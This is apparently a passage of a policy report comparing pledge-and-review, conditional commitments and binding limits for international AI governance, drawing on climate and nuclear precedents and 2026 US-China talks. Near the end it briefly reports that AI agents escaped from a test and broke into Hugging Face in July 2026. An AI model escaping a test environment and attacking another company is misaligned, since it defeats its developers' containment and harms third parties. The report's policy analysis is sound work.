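One or two free riders (players who put in five chips or fewer in the first stage) practically guaranteed a bad result, partly because the more cooperative players then cut their own contributions in the second stage. Players who pledged little nearly always gave little, but those who pledged a lot only sometimes gave a lot. If governments behave similarly, a weak national AI commitment would reliably predict weak action, but a strong one would be poor evidence of what the government will do.

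The students in the game could see exactly what everyone else had contributed, an advantage that review would lack in practice. But they played for real only once, so the game left out what supporters of pledge-and-review count on most, the chance for pledges to grow in later rounds. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review did harm, and they recommend adding other measures to it rather than replacing it.

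Repeated pledging has not done better. In *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) put 371 participants in Singapore into groups of three. Each player chose how much to produce, and higher total production by the group raised the risk that a member would lose the round's earnings. After three ordinary rounds, the players in some versions made five successive sets of pledges, each lasting three rounds. The group voted on the pledges, and then each player decided whether to join.

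Across the different versions of the game, 67 to 89 per cent of players joined the agreement, and over 90 per cent of their later choices kept within their pledges. But only 13 to 33 per cent of pledges were below the player's starting production. Production averaged between 23.5 and 24.0 units with pledges and 23.5 with no agreement, while the best level for the group was 19.2. Automatic fines for exceeding a pledge improved compliance but did not reduce production, because players could avoid the fines by promising little or staying out. Letting players rate one another, with a tree planted in the winner's name, did not help either.

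These players had no rule of progression, so the experiment shows only that repetition alone did not produce a ratchet. A half-hour game also could not include the falling costs and new industries that Hale's argument relies on. The experiments are better evidence about how people respond to the incentives of a self-set pledge than about how those incentives might change over twenty years.

### Objections specific to AI

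In the ten-state game, a free rider gains only by avoiding the burden of restraint. In AI, a state that carries on while others hold back also gains a lead over them. Suppose this lead is worth another 0.5 for each unit of restraint the state withholds. Each unit of restraint then loses the state 1.3 instead of 0.8, and a single defector from full cooperation ends up with 23 instead of 18. Full restraint is still worth only 10 to each state, because nobody gains or loses a lead when all hold back together. Harvard International Review similarly suggests that the United States and China may have less political will to regulate themselves in AI than in climate policy.

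The lead may also be short. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

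These payoffs depend on what governments believe. A government that expected the race to end in disaster for its own population would see little value in winning, and would want to stop as long as the others stopped too. The MIRI researchers are counting on such a change of mind. But that change would also strengthen self-set commitments, so it is unfair to compare a strict treaty among frightened governments with a loose one among complacent governments.

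A second difference is that some AI harms cannot be undone, whereas a state that misses a climate target can cut emissions faster in the next round. Scher and colleagues argue that restrictions on AI have to come before anyone has trained a dangerous system. Afterwards, governments would have to control every use of that system and the training of new ones, which would require far more intrusive inspection. Meanwhile, AI chips would keep spreading to places that nobody monitors. Even a frank stocktake that found the shortfall by then would come too late.

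Long gaps between pledges make this worse. METR measures progress in AI by the time horizon, the length of task (counted in the hours a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. By several 2026 estimates, horizons double about every four months. These include Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) and the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), which uses tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. At that rate, horizons would double 15 times in one five-year Paris cycle, growing more than 32,000-fold. A commitment written for models that could do an hour's work would still be in force when models could do tasks that take a skilled person about 16 working years.

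That calculation is not a forecast. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In March it had corrected its method, which cut its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the doubling time since 2019 at about 196 days. Even at that slower rate, time horizons would double nine times in five years, growing by a factor of about 500.

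A pledge tied to training compute would similarly go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds every year. If a government promised to test every model trained above a fixed threshold, then five years later a run just below the threshold would produce a model that would have needed 243 times as much compute when the pledge was made. Annual pledges would reduce the problem, but there would still be three doublings a year at the faster rate, and experts need time to write and review the reports.

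### Limits instead of pledges

Scher and colleagues propose common limits instead of letting each state set its own. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit would rule out training new models on the scale of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could go on using existing models.

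To check compliance, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities. Since better algorithms could make up for the limit on compute, the agreement would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence. Violators would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, and finally action to disrupt their projects.

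*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, turns similar ideas into treaty language. States would have 120 days to consolidate their chips. A new agency could order a pause if a monitored run showed worrying abilities, and its director could change the compute limits immediately, subject to council approval within thirty days. This would be much faster than waiting for some 190 governments to revise their own pledges. The drafters admit that their numbers are guesses and that they are not well versed in international law.

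The draft also denies chips to states that stay outside, which may give it an advantage over climate policy. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that a club of willing states cannot keep the benefit of its emission cuts from outsiders, so states lose nothing by staying out. Chips, by contrast, come from a concentrated supply chain, and members could refuse to sell them to outsiders. This threat might work on most countries, but it would work less well on the United States or China, whose cooperation any embargo would need.

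*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would set a compute threshold above which developers must undergo audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Unlike the MIRI plan, the treaty would not otherwise require a halt.

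Much would therefore depend on the threshold and the tests. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review put the threshold anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range, and some experts want it revised every couple of months. The tests are immature, and the UK's institute has said they cannot certify a system as safe. A model that scores well on a test of biological knowledge may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. An auditor might have the legal power to stop a company but lack the evidence to justify using it. Some researchers would deal with this by making developers prove that their models are safe.

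Scher and colleagues at MIRI acknowledge that their plan would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. Governments could abuse its system for monitoring chips and researchers, although Scher and colleagues think that a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", and they expect the halt might have to last for decades. The plan could still fail if a state hid a project, or if someone found a way to build powerful AI with far less compute.

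Supporters of pledge-and-review reply more simply that no major power has accepted such terms. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt, and a year later Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. A strict treaty restrains neither country if neither signs it. Critics can answer that a treaty both countries sign without changing what they do is no more of a restraint, and may persuade the public that governments have dealt with the problem.

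Scher and colleagues suggest introducing their agreement in stages, starting with measures to build confidence and make AI development more transparent. These steps would resemble the reporting half of a pledge-and-review treaty. The later stages are harder to secure, because agreeing to publish information does not commit a government to stop training models. When the limits were due to begin, it would again have to choose between complying and free-riding on other countries' restraint.

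## The case for commitments that depend on what rivals do

A country gains from free-riding only while the others keep restraining themselves. If they stopped as soon as it cheated, it would gain little. This is the idea behind a conditional commitment, a pledge that takes effect, or grows, only if named countries do the same.

In October 2015, weeks before the Paris climate conference, the physicist David MacKay and the economists Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft made the case for conditional commitments in *Price carbon – I will if you will*, published in *Nature*. They expected self-set pledges to disappoint, because a government that pledges more gets nothing in return from the others. They wanted governments to negotiate a common minimum carbon price instead, which each would adopt if the others did too. Each country would keep the money it raised, and a fund would help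 bring in poorer countries. They argued that "I will if you will" is the most robust pattern of cooperation in studies of free-riding.

### Changing one rule of the game

In the ten-state game, each unit of restraint took 1 from the state that exercised it and gave 0.2 to each of the ten. Suppose each state can still pledge up to 10 units, but has to deliver only as much as the lowest pledge. If the lowest pledge is 4, all ten states contribute 4, including any that offered 10. The total of 40 units is worth 8 to each state, so each ends up 4 better off.

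Under this rule, a state that raises the common level by one unit gives up 1 and gets back 2, because the other nine states each add a unit too. Offering the full 10 is also safe, because if another state offers only 3, everyone contributes 3. Offering less than 10 can only lower what everyone contributes. The rule removes the reward for racing ahead, since no state can gain a lead while others hold back.

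Some experimental evidence supports commitments that depend on what rivals do. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, had people with different costs and benefits negotiate contributions to a common good. Groups that bargained over one level for everybody cooperated more than groups whose members made individual commitments or groups that tried to tailor a commitment to each member. The result held whether or not the experimenters enforced the agreements, though enforcement helped.

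The weakness of the rule is that the least willing state sets the level. If one government thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated, it might value a unit of restraint at 0.05 instead of 0.2. It would then gain 0.5 and give up 1 for each unit the common level rises, so it would pledge zero and hold everyone else to zero. The other nine could go on without it, since matched restraint among nine still returns 1.8 for each 1 given up. But a group of five only breaks even, and a group of two loses. If the United States and China are the only states that matter, each has to value a unit of restraint at more than 0.5, which is two and a half times the value in the game. Whether they do depends on how dangerous they think AI is, which the treaty's wording cannot settle.

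### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Two standard games show what else the rule assumes. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state's best outcome is to race while its rival holds back. In the stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, a state's best outcome is for both to hold back. The numbers below are invented, and only their order matters much.

| Outcome for one state | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
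|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races, its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 |
| It holds back, its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the stag hunt, a state wants to do whatever its rival does, and it races only because it doubts that the rival will hold back. With these payoffs, it should hold back if it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. A conditional pledge can give it that confidence without penalties, because neither side gains by cheating.

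In the prisoner's dilemma, both governments would make the same pledge and then break it if nobody could see. A conditional pledge works only if the other side notices a breach and reacts in time. Suppose the ten-state game with the added prize for a lead runs for three years. Full restraint earns each state 10 a year, or 30 in all. A secret defector earns 23 a year until the others find out, after which everyone races and nobody gains anything. If they find out after one year, the defector has earned 23, less than it would have earned by keeping its pledge. If they take two years, it has earned 46, which is more. Detection has to be even faster if a defector can use its head start to gain an advantage that the others can't reverse.

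Conditional commitments don't help in what game theorists call deadlock, where a government prefers racing even to mutual restraint because it expects to win and thinks winning is worth the danger. At a press conference on 20 November 2026, Trump put the United States first and China second in AI and added, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). (SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI.) A president who means that literally is close to deadlock. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks Trump's belief that the United States is ahead gives him more leeway to approve talks, though Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

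### Conditional pledges under Paris

The Paris Agreement already contains conditional pledges, but most depend on help and hardly any on what rivals do. Many developing countries divide their national pledge (NDC) into a part they will carry out themselves and a larger part that depends on receiving foreign finance, technology or training. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2024* calculated that the unconditional parts, if fully implemented, would cut global emissions in 2030 by 4 per cent from their 2019 level. Adding the conditional parts would raise the cut to 10 per cent. In the 2025 edition, including the conditional parts lowers projected warming this century from 2.5 °C to 2.3 °C.

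Pledges that depend on outside funding are a useful addition, but they won't be carried out until somebody pays. An AI treaty could use this type of condition for states that lack the staff to test models. The condition would do little about a race between two rich countries.

Governments have occasionally tried reciprocal commitments. Before the Copenhagen conference, the European Union, which had promised to cut emissions by 20 per cent by 2020, offered 30 per cent if other developed countries made comparable efforts. Australia promised 5 per cent and offered 15 or even 25 per cent as part of a strong global deal. Neither raised its target. Each decided for itself whether others had done enough to trigger its offer, and neither had said exactly how much would be enough.

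### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives are the strongest historical evidence for reciprocal restraint. Under them, Washington and Moscow withdrew thousands of tactical nuclear weapons (short-range arms for use on or near a battlefield) without signing anything. George H. W. Bush began the initiatives six weeks after a failed coup in Moscow had raised the question of who controlled the Soviet warheads spread across the republics.

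| Date | Leader | What he announced |
|---|---|---|
| 27 September 1991 | George H. W. Bush | Destroy all nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles; remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft; take strategic bombers off alert |
| 5 October 1991 | Mikhail Gorbachev | Destroy nuclear artillery shells, mines and tactical missile warheads; remove tactical weapons from ships and multipurpose submarines; take bombers and about 500 long-range missiles off alert; stop nuclear tests for a year |
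| 28 January 1992 | George H. W. Bush | Stop making new warheads for submarine missiles; cancel a small mobile missile; limit the B-2 bomber fleet to 20 |
| 29 January 1992 | Boris Yeltsin | Destroy a third of sea-based tactical warheads, half of those for air defence and half of those for tactical aircraft |

Bush asked the Soviet Union to respond but did not make his first step depend on its answer. Gorbachev replied in eight days. By May 1992 the tactical weapons in the other former Soviet republics had gone back to Russia, and in July Bush announced that the American withdrawal was complete. By contrast, the START treaty on long-range weapons, which the two countries signed in July 1991, had taken nine years to negotiate.

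The later record is less encouraging. The United States dismantled the last of its nuclear artillery shells in 2003. Russia reported large reductions, but no inspector could confirm them, and in 2004 an American official said publicly that Moscow had not entirely kept its promises. Russia's foreign ministry replied that the initiatives were gestures of goodwill, not obligations. The Pentagon's *Nuclear Posture Review* of 2018 estimated that Russia had up to 2,000 tactical warheads. It also proposed a new American nuclear cruise missile for ships or submarines, which had carried such missiles until Bush withdrew them. In 2023 Russia began stationing tactical weapons in Belarus.

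The American and Soviet withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons achieved a great deal quickly, but nothing bound either country to maintain them. It is also debatable how much restraint they involved. After German reunification, short-range missiles based in western Germany would have landed mostly on Germans, and the American army had little further use for them. Both countries also kept thousands of long-range warheads, so neither risked falling behind by moving first. Their situation looks more like a stag hunt, in which each side does best to cooperate if the other does, than a prisoner's dilemma. By contrast, a government that paused frontier AI training would be giving up what it is racing for.

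An earlier Soviet attempt shows that being able to observe a rival doesn't help if the rival doesn't want to stop. In August 1985 Gorbachev halted nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. Seismographs let each side easily detect the other's tests, but Ronald Reagan's administration wanted to keep testing and did. Gorbachev extended the halt several times before the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

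### Anthropic's lead condition

The clearest conditional commitment in AI so far comes from a company. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models, Anthropic used to promise to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

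There is a good argument for letting a company's commitment to pause depend on its rivals. If a careful company stops and a careless one overtakes it, the world gets the dangerous model anyway, from a worse developer. But a commitment to pause only while holding a significant lead works differently from "I will if you will". Suppose two companies have this policy, one is six months ahead, and both count more than three months as a significant lead. The leader pauses for three months and then starts again, while the follower never pauses. Under a matching pledge, both could stop for as long as both were willing. If the companies are level, the lead condition produces no pause at all, although that is when each has the strongest reason to cut corners. Each company also has to judge its own lead without seeing its rivals' unreleased models.

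In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei tries to supply what the policy lacks. He proposes three steps, and Anthropic committed to the first, embedding outside evaluators in the company, without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry had to pace the frontier and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). As with Bush and Gorbachev, one side moved first and the other followed within days. Embedded evaluators could also help with the later steps, because if they are allowed to report what they see, rivals have some way of knowing whether a company that says it has slowed down has done so.

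The second step is coordination on the pace itself, which no company can do alone. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). If every company slowed only as much as every other did, his refusal alone would mean that none slowed. Companies that agree among themselves to produce less also risk prosecution under antitrust law, so a government would probably have to approve the arrangement. That government would then face the same question about Chinese developers, so the third step is cooperation between states.

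### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Beijing confirmed in May 2026, around the time of Trump's state visit, that China and the United States would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). Both governments were worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that a first session had taken place in the United States as part of the regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At those consultations, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had pressed for a channel the two countries could use to alert each other to serious incidents.

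After Xi Jinping's visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, the two governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, a further exchange in November and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House described much the same arrangement but called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use that term, which does not appear in the Chinese list. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained what would count as an incident or what the two sides would tell each other.

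American officials quickly moved to limit the scope of the US-China dialogue on superintelligence. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

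Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent explained in more detail what Washington wanted. The two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and try to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, through which Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

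The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ more than the September accounts did. In the Chinese account, relayed by Global Times (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks, and for AI to remain under human control. Chinese state media also reported an agreement to draw up an action plan for relations in general. The White House had not published its own account when The Straits Times published *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

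The American version came from interviews and a press conference. On 20 November, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the military understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and neither government has said how anyone would monitor it.

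Also on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", though he gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and during the Asian trip he was still attacking "globalist regulation". The word "joint" suggests that he may accept limits on American companies if China's companies get the same ones, as MacKay and his colleagues would predict. The evidence is thin, though, because agreeing to guardrails in general doesn't commit him to any particular limit.

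The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. About two weeks beforehand, Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to a report on the Russian news site aif.ru, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Neither government has published a text of the guardrails. In September, a White House official said that the United States, the summit's host, would press the other members not to set up AI oversight bodies, according to Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. Any guardrails will therefore probably remain between the two governments.

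The two countries have so far announced nothing that requires either to slow down. The incident channel may still help with observation, since a government that hears promptly about a rogue system abroad is less likely to mistake it for an attack. The military promise is much harder to observe than the removal of missiles from a ship, because a foreign government can't see whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or just clicked to approve it.

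The same two governments have negotiated tariff cuts on $30 billion worth of goods in each direction, which customs officers can count, but they left Shenzhen without a date for the cuts to start. If matched concessions are this slow when both sides can count them, matched limits on AI will take longer.

### When each side waits for the other

Critics say conditional commitments give governments a respectable reason to do nothing. In July 1997, before the Kyoto Protocol was adopted, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 that the United States should not sign any climate treaty that bound developed countries unless it also set commitments for developing countries in the same period. China could reply that rich countries had caused most of the problem and should go first. Both positions were defensible, and together they produced no cuts in either country. The argument over AI has begun in much the same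 way, with American companies and politicians citing China as the reason not to slow down.

Much depends on how the condition is worded. If two governments each promise to hold back once the other has held back for a month, both can race forever without breaking their promises. If each instead promises to stop on 1 March provided the other has made the same promise by then, neither has to stop first.

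Treaties often make commitments depend on what other states do through their rules on entry into force. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals needed ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. A state that ratified early took on no duties until enough others had joined, so there was no penalty for going first. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by all 44 states on a named list. It is still not in force, because the United States and China, among others, have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. An AI treaty that waited for every state with advanced chips could stall in the same way. One that waited only for the United States, China and a few others would be easier to bring into force, but either of those two could still block it.

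Pledge-and-review can accommodate conditions without much change. A national AI commitment could have two parts, as many NDCs do. The unconditional part would cover what a government has reason to do whatever its rivals decide, such as testing models and reporting accidents. The conditional part would name the rivals, the exact step they had to take, the date, and someone other than the government to decide whether the condition had been met. If the European Union's 30 per cent offer had included those details, its partners would at least have known how to trigger it. A government that wanted only an excuse for inaction would avoid writing them down, and the other parties would notice the omission.

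## What binding procedural duties add to a self-set pledge

A treaty could also make such an omission a breach of international law. It could let each government write its own national AI commitment but require it to file one by a set date, give reasons for it, report on it and answer questions about it. These duties are procedural because they govern only how a state makes and follows up its commitment. Most of the binding duties in the Paris Agreement are of this kind, so it is the best guide to what they can achieve.

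### Hard, soft and non-binding terms

Soon after governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the international lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter called it "essentially a statement of good intentions", and another, Richard Falk, called it voluntary. Bodansky thinks both confused legal force with precision and enforcement. A rule is legally binding if officials and judges regard it as law that they have to follow. Many treaties are binding even though they are vague, no court has the power to apply them and nobody punishes a breach. Countries can also be punished without breaking a rule, as under the American law that provides for trade sanctions against those that undermine an international conservation programme.

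In *The 2015 Paris Agreement*, Rajamani places the core provisions on a spectrum from hard obligations through soft ones to "non-obligations". The duty to communicate an NDC every five years is hard. The recommendation that developed countries "should" adopt economy-wide targets is soft. The parties' recognition that adapting to climate change is a global challenge is a non-obligation, because it requires nothing of anyone. Rajamani thinks that the boundaries are blurred and that each kind of provision is useful.

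Bodansky gives several reasons why legal force might matter even without penalties. Most countries need their legislature's approval to ratify a treaty, so ratification shows some support at home. Officials may also feel more bound by law than by a political promise, other governments judge a breach of law more harshly, and campaigners can use the treaty against their own government. But he considers the empirical research inconclusive. The Helsinki Declaration of 1975, which was explicitly non-binding, became one of the most successful human rights instruments because regular review conferences drew attention to the Soviet bloc's record.

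### How much discretion the Court left

Some participants in the proceedings for the International Court of Justice's July 2025 climate opinion argued that the content of an NDC was "self-defined" (paragraph 237). The court disagreed, holding that Article 4.2's silence on content does not give states unfettered discretion (239).

The judges found the limits elsewhere in the treaty, starting with the progression clause in Article 4.3. Bodansky had read its "will" as creating no duty, but the Court held that the word is prescriptive (240) and that a state's NDCs must become more demanding over time (241). The Court then inferred limits on the content of NDCs from the procedural rules. Parties must account for their NDCs in a transparent and comparable way, and the judges thought these rules would be "meaningless" if a government could promise whatever it liked (244). They concluded that each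 NDC must be capable of making an adequate contribution to the temperature goal (242), and that all NDCs together must be capable of achieving it (245).

The Court requires each state to exercise due diligence, a standard of care that varies with the circumstances. A state must do its utmost to ensure that its NDC represents its highest possible ambition (246). The standard rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm (275), with scientific knowledge (283 and 284) and with the state's own capabilities (290 to 292). To carry out the NDC, a government may need laws, administrative procedures and an enforcement system, and it has to be vigilant enough to make them work (253). Due diligence also includes regulating private companies, and a state is responsible if it fails to do so, although the companies' emissions are not themselves attributed to it (428).

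Several of the Court's findings strengthen procedural duties in particular. States can be held responsible for breaching procedural duties separately from substantive ones (289), and a breach exists even if it caused no damage (433). A party to the Paris Agreement that has suffered no injury may still hold another party responsible for breaching its main duties to limit emissions, though it cannot claim compensation for itself (441 to 443). If an NDC is inadequate, a competent court could order the state to adopt one that meets its obligations (446).

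The difficulty is finding a court with jurisdiction. The Paris compliance committee cannot settle disputes or provide remedies (416), and the Court can hear a case between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. The opinion is only advisory, although Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences* notes that all fifteen judges supported it and that it carries legal, political and moral weight.

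An AI treaty could copy the words "highest possible ambition", but a judge would have less guidance in interpreting them. In the climate case, the Court had a temperature goal and the first stocktake's estimate that limiting warming to 1.5 °C requires cutting global emissions by 43 per cent from 2019 levels by 2030 (243). It also had scientific reports it could treat as authoritative and an established duty to prevent significant environmental harm. If an AI treaty had no measurable goal, nobody could say whether one country's testing rule was an adequate contribution.

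Other parts of the reasoning would transfer more easily to AI. The Court agreed with an earlier tribunal that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" (294), so scientific disagreement about the dangers of AI would not by itself excuse inaction. It also repeated the rule that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states (272). A state harmed by AI agents operating from abroad might invoke that rule, but would have to prove what the other government knew.

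The opinion may also make governments more cautious. States that joined Paris believing they controlled the content of their NDCs learned nearly ten years later that their discretion was limited. A government negotiating an AI treaty might therefore insist on a clause stating that no court may review the content of its commitment. Such a clause would keep the procedural duties but prevent a court from deriving limits on the commitment's content from them, as the Court did for NDCs.

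### The Council of Europe's AI convention

One AI treaty already sets binding duties and gives states a wide choice of measures for meeting them. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The Convention is meant to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it covers more than frontier AI and deals mainly with how people use the technology.

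Article 1 of the Council of Europe's AI convention obliges each party to adopt or maintain "appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" and to make them stricter where harm is more likely or more severe. Each party decides what is appropriate. The explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) is, by its own terms, not an authoritative interpretation, so the parties will largely have to work out the meaning among themselves. Article 16 requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks. It also requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government would meet this last duty without banning anything, provided it had considered the question.

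The Council of Europe's Convention applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, Article 3(1)(b) says each party must "address risks and impacts" and declare how it will do so. The party can apply the Convention's principles and obligations to these companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it can amend its declaration at any time.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the three declarations made so far. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private actors. The European Union will do so by implementing its AI Act, which it passed before signing the Convention. For the EU, the treaty therefore adds reporting and review to the Act but requires little else that is new, and the EU's commitment changes whenever it amends the Act. Ukraine declared that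 it would take other appropriate measures consistent with the Convention's purpose, but named none. If the climate judges' objection to empty formalities applied here, Ukraine's declaration would be an obvious example.

Under Article 24, a party must report within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done to apply the Convention to public authorities and to address the risks from private companies. The Convention's Conference of the Parties decides the format and process for these reports. Under Article 23, the Conference also helps parties implement the Convention, recommends how to interpret it, considers amendments, exchanges information and helps settle disputes amicably, but it cannot impose penalties. Each party must also have an effective and independent domestic body to oversee compliance. Unlike the Paris Agreement, the Convention has no expectation of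 progression and no stocktake, so a party could file the same report every time without departing from any agreed direction.

The exclusions matter more for frontier AI. Article 3(2) frees a party from applying the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that it respects international law and its own democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a blanket exemption and notes that it applies whatever type of entity carries out the activities, which would include a private developer working for an intelligence agency. It also criticises the lack of clarity about the private sector's obligations. The Convention also excludes national defence, and it excludes research on systems not yet available for use unless testing could interfere with human rights,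 democracy or the rule of law.

The research exclusion would remove much of what an AI safety treaty is meant to monitor, because frontier developers train and test their models before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, escaped from a test. The treaty should cover such a test from the start, before anyone knows how it will end, even though one could argue that the exception for dangerous testing covers a test that ends in an attack on another company.

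The Convention is not yet in force. By late October 2026, 20 states and the European Union had signed it, including the United States but not China, and only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The European Parliament had backed ratification by 455 votes to 101, according to Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*. According to LexBlog, the Convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states. Even if the Convention entered into force in July 2027, the first reports would not be due until July 2029, almost five years after it opened for signature.

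In the meantime, the treaty may influence the law by another route. The journal article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the treaty's principles can guide the development of human rights standards. Judges could then draw on them in cases about AI under older human rights treaties. That would mostly help people harmed by an AI system in use and do little about training runs.

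### Six duties an AI treaty could make binding

Suppose a government pledges that outside specialists will test every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP before release. The treaty lets the government choose the threshold and test but binds it to six procedural duties.

| Duty | What a court or review body could find to be a breach | What would still be lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a commitment | Missing the deadline, or leaving out required details | Promising little |
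| Justify it | Giving no reasons, or reasons that the state's own reports contradict | Giving weak reasons |
| Report incidents | Concealing a known incident, or having no system for learning of them | Having had the incident, if the state took proper care |
| Open itself to review | Refusing to answer questions, hand over records or admit reviewers | Rejecting the reviewers' advice |
| Progress | Replacing the commitment with a weaker one | Taking a very small step forward |
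| Explain a retreat | Weakening the commitment without notice or reasons | Weakening it after notice and reasons |

The usefulness of a duty to submit depends on what a submission must contain. A treaty could require each commitment to state which models it covers, what their developers must do, from what date, and which authority is responsible. If a commitment depends on a rival's conduct, the treaty could also require it to state the exact trigger. A reviewer could then use a checklist to reject an empty document like Ukraine's declaration, without judging its ambition.

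The duty to justify a pledge has a precedent in the Paris rules, which require each party to explain how it considers its NDC fair and ambitious in the light of its national circumstances (248). In the AI example, the government would have to explain why it chose 10^26 FLOP. Suppose it wrote that this threshold covered all its frontier models, but its first report listed no models, even though one of its companies had just released one of the strongest in the world. The reviewers could find that the justification was false and ask for a new one, but they couldn't order a lower threshold.

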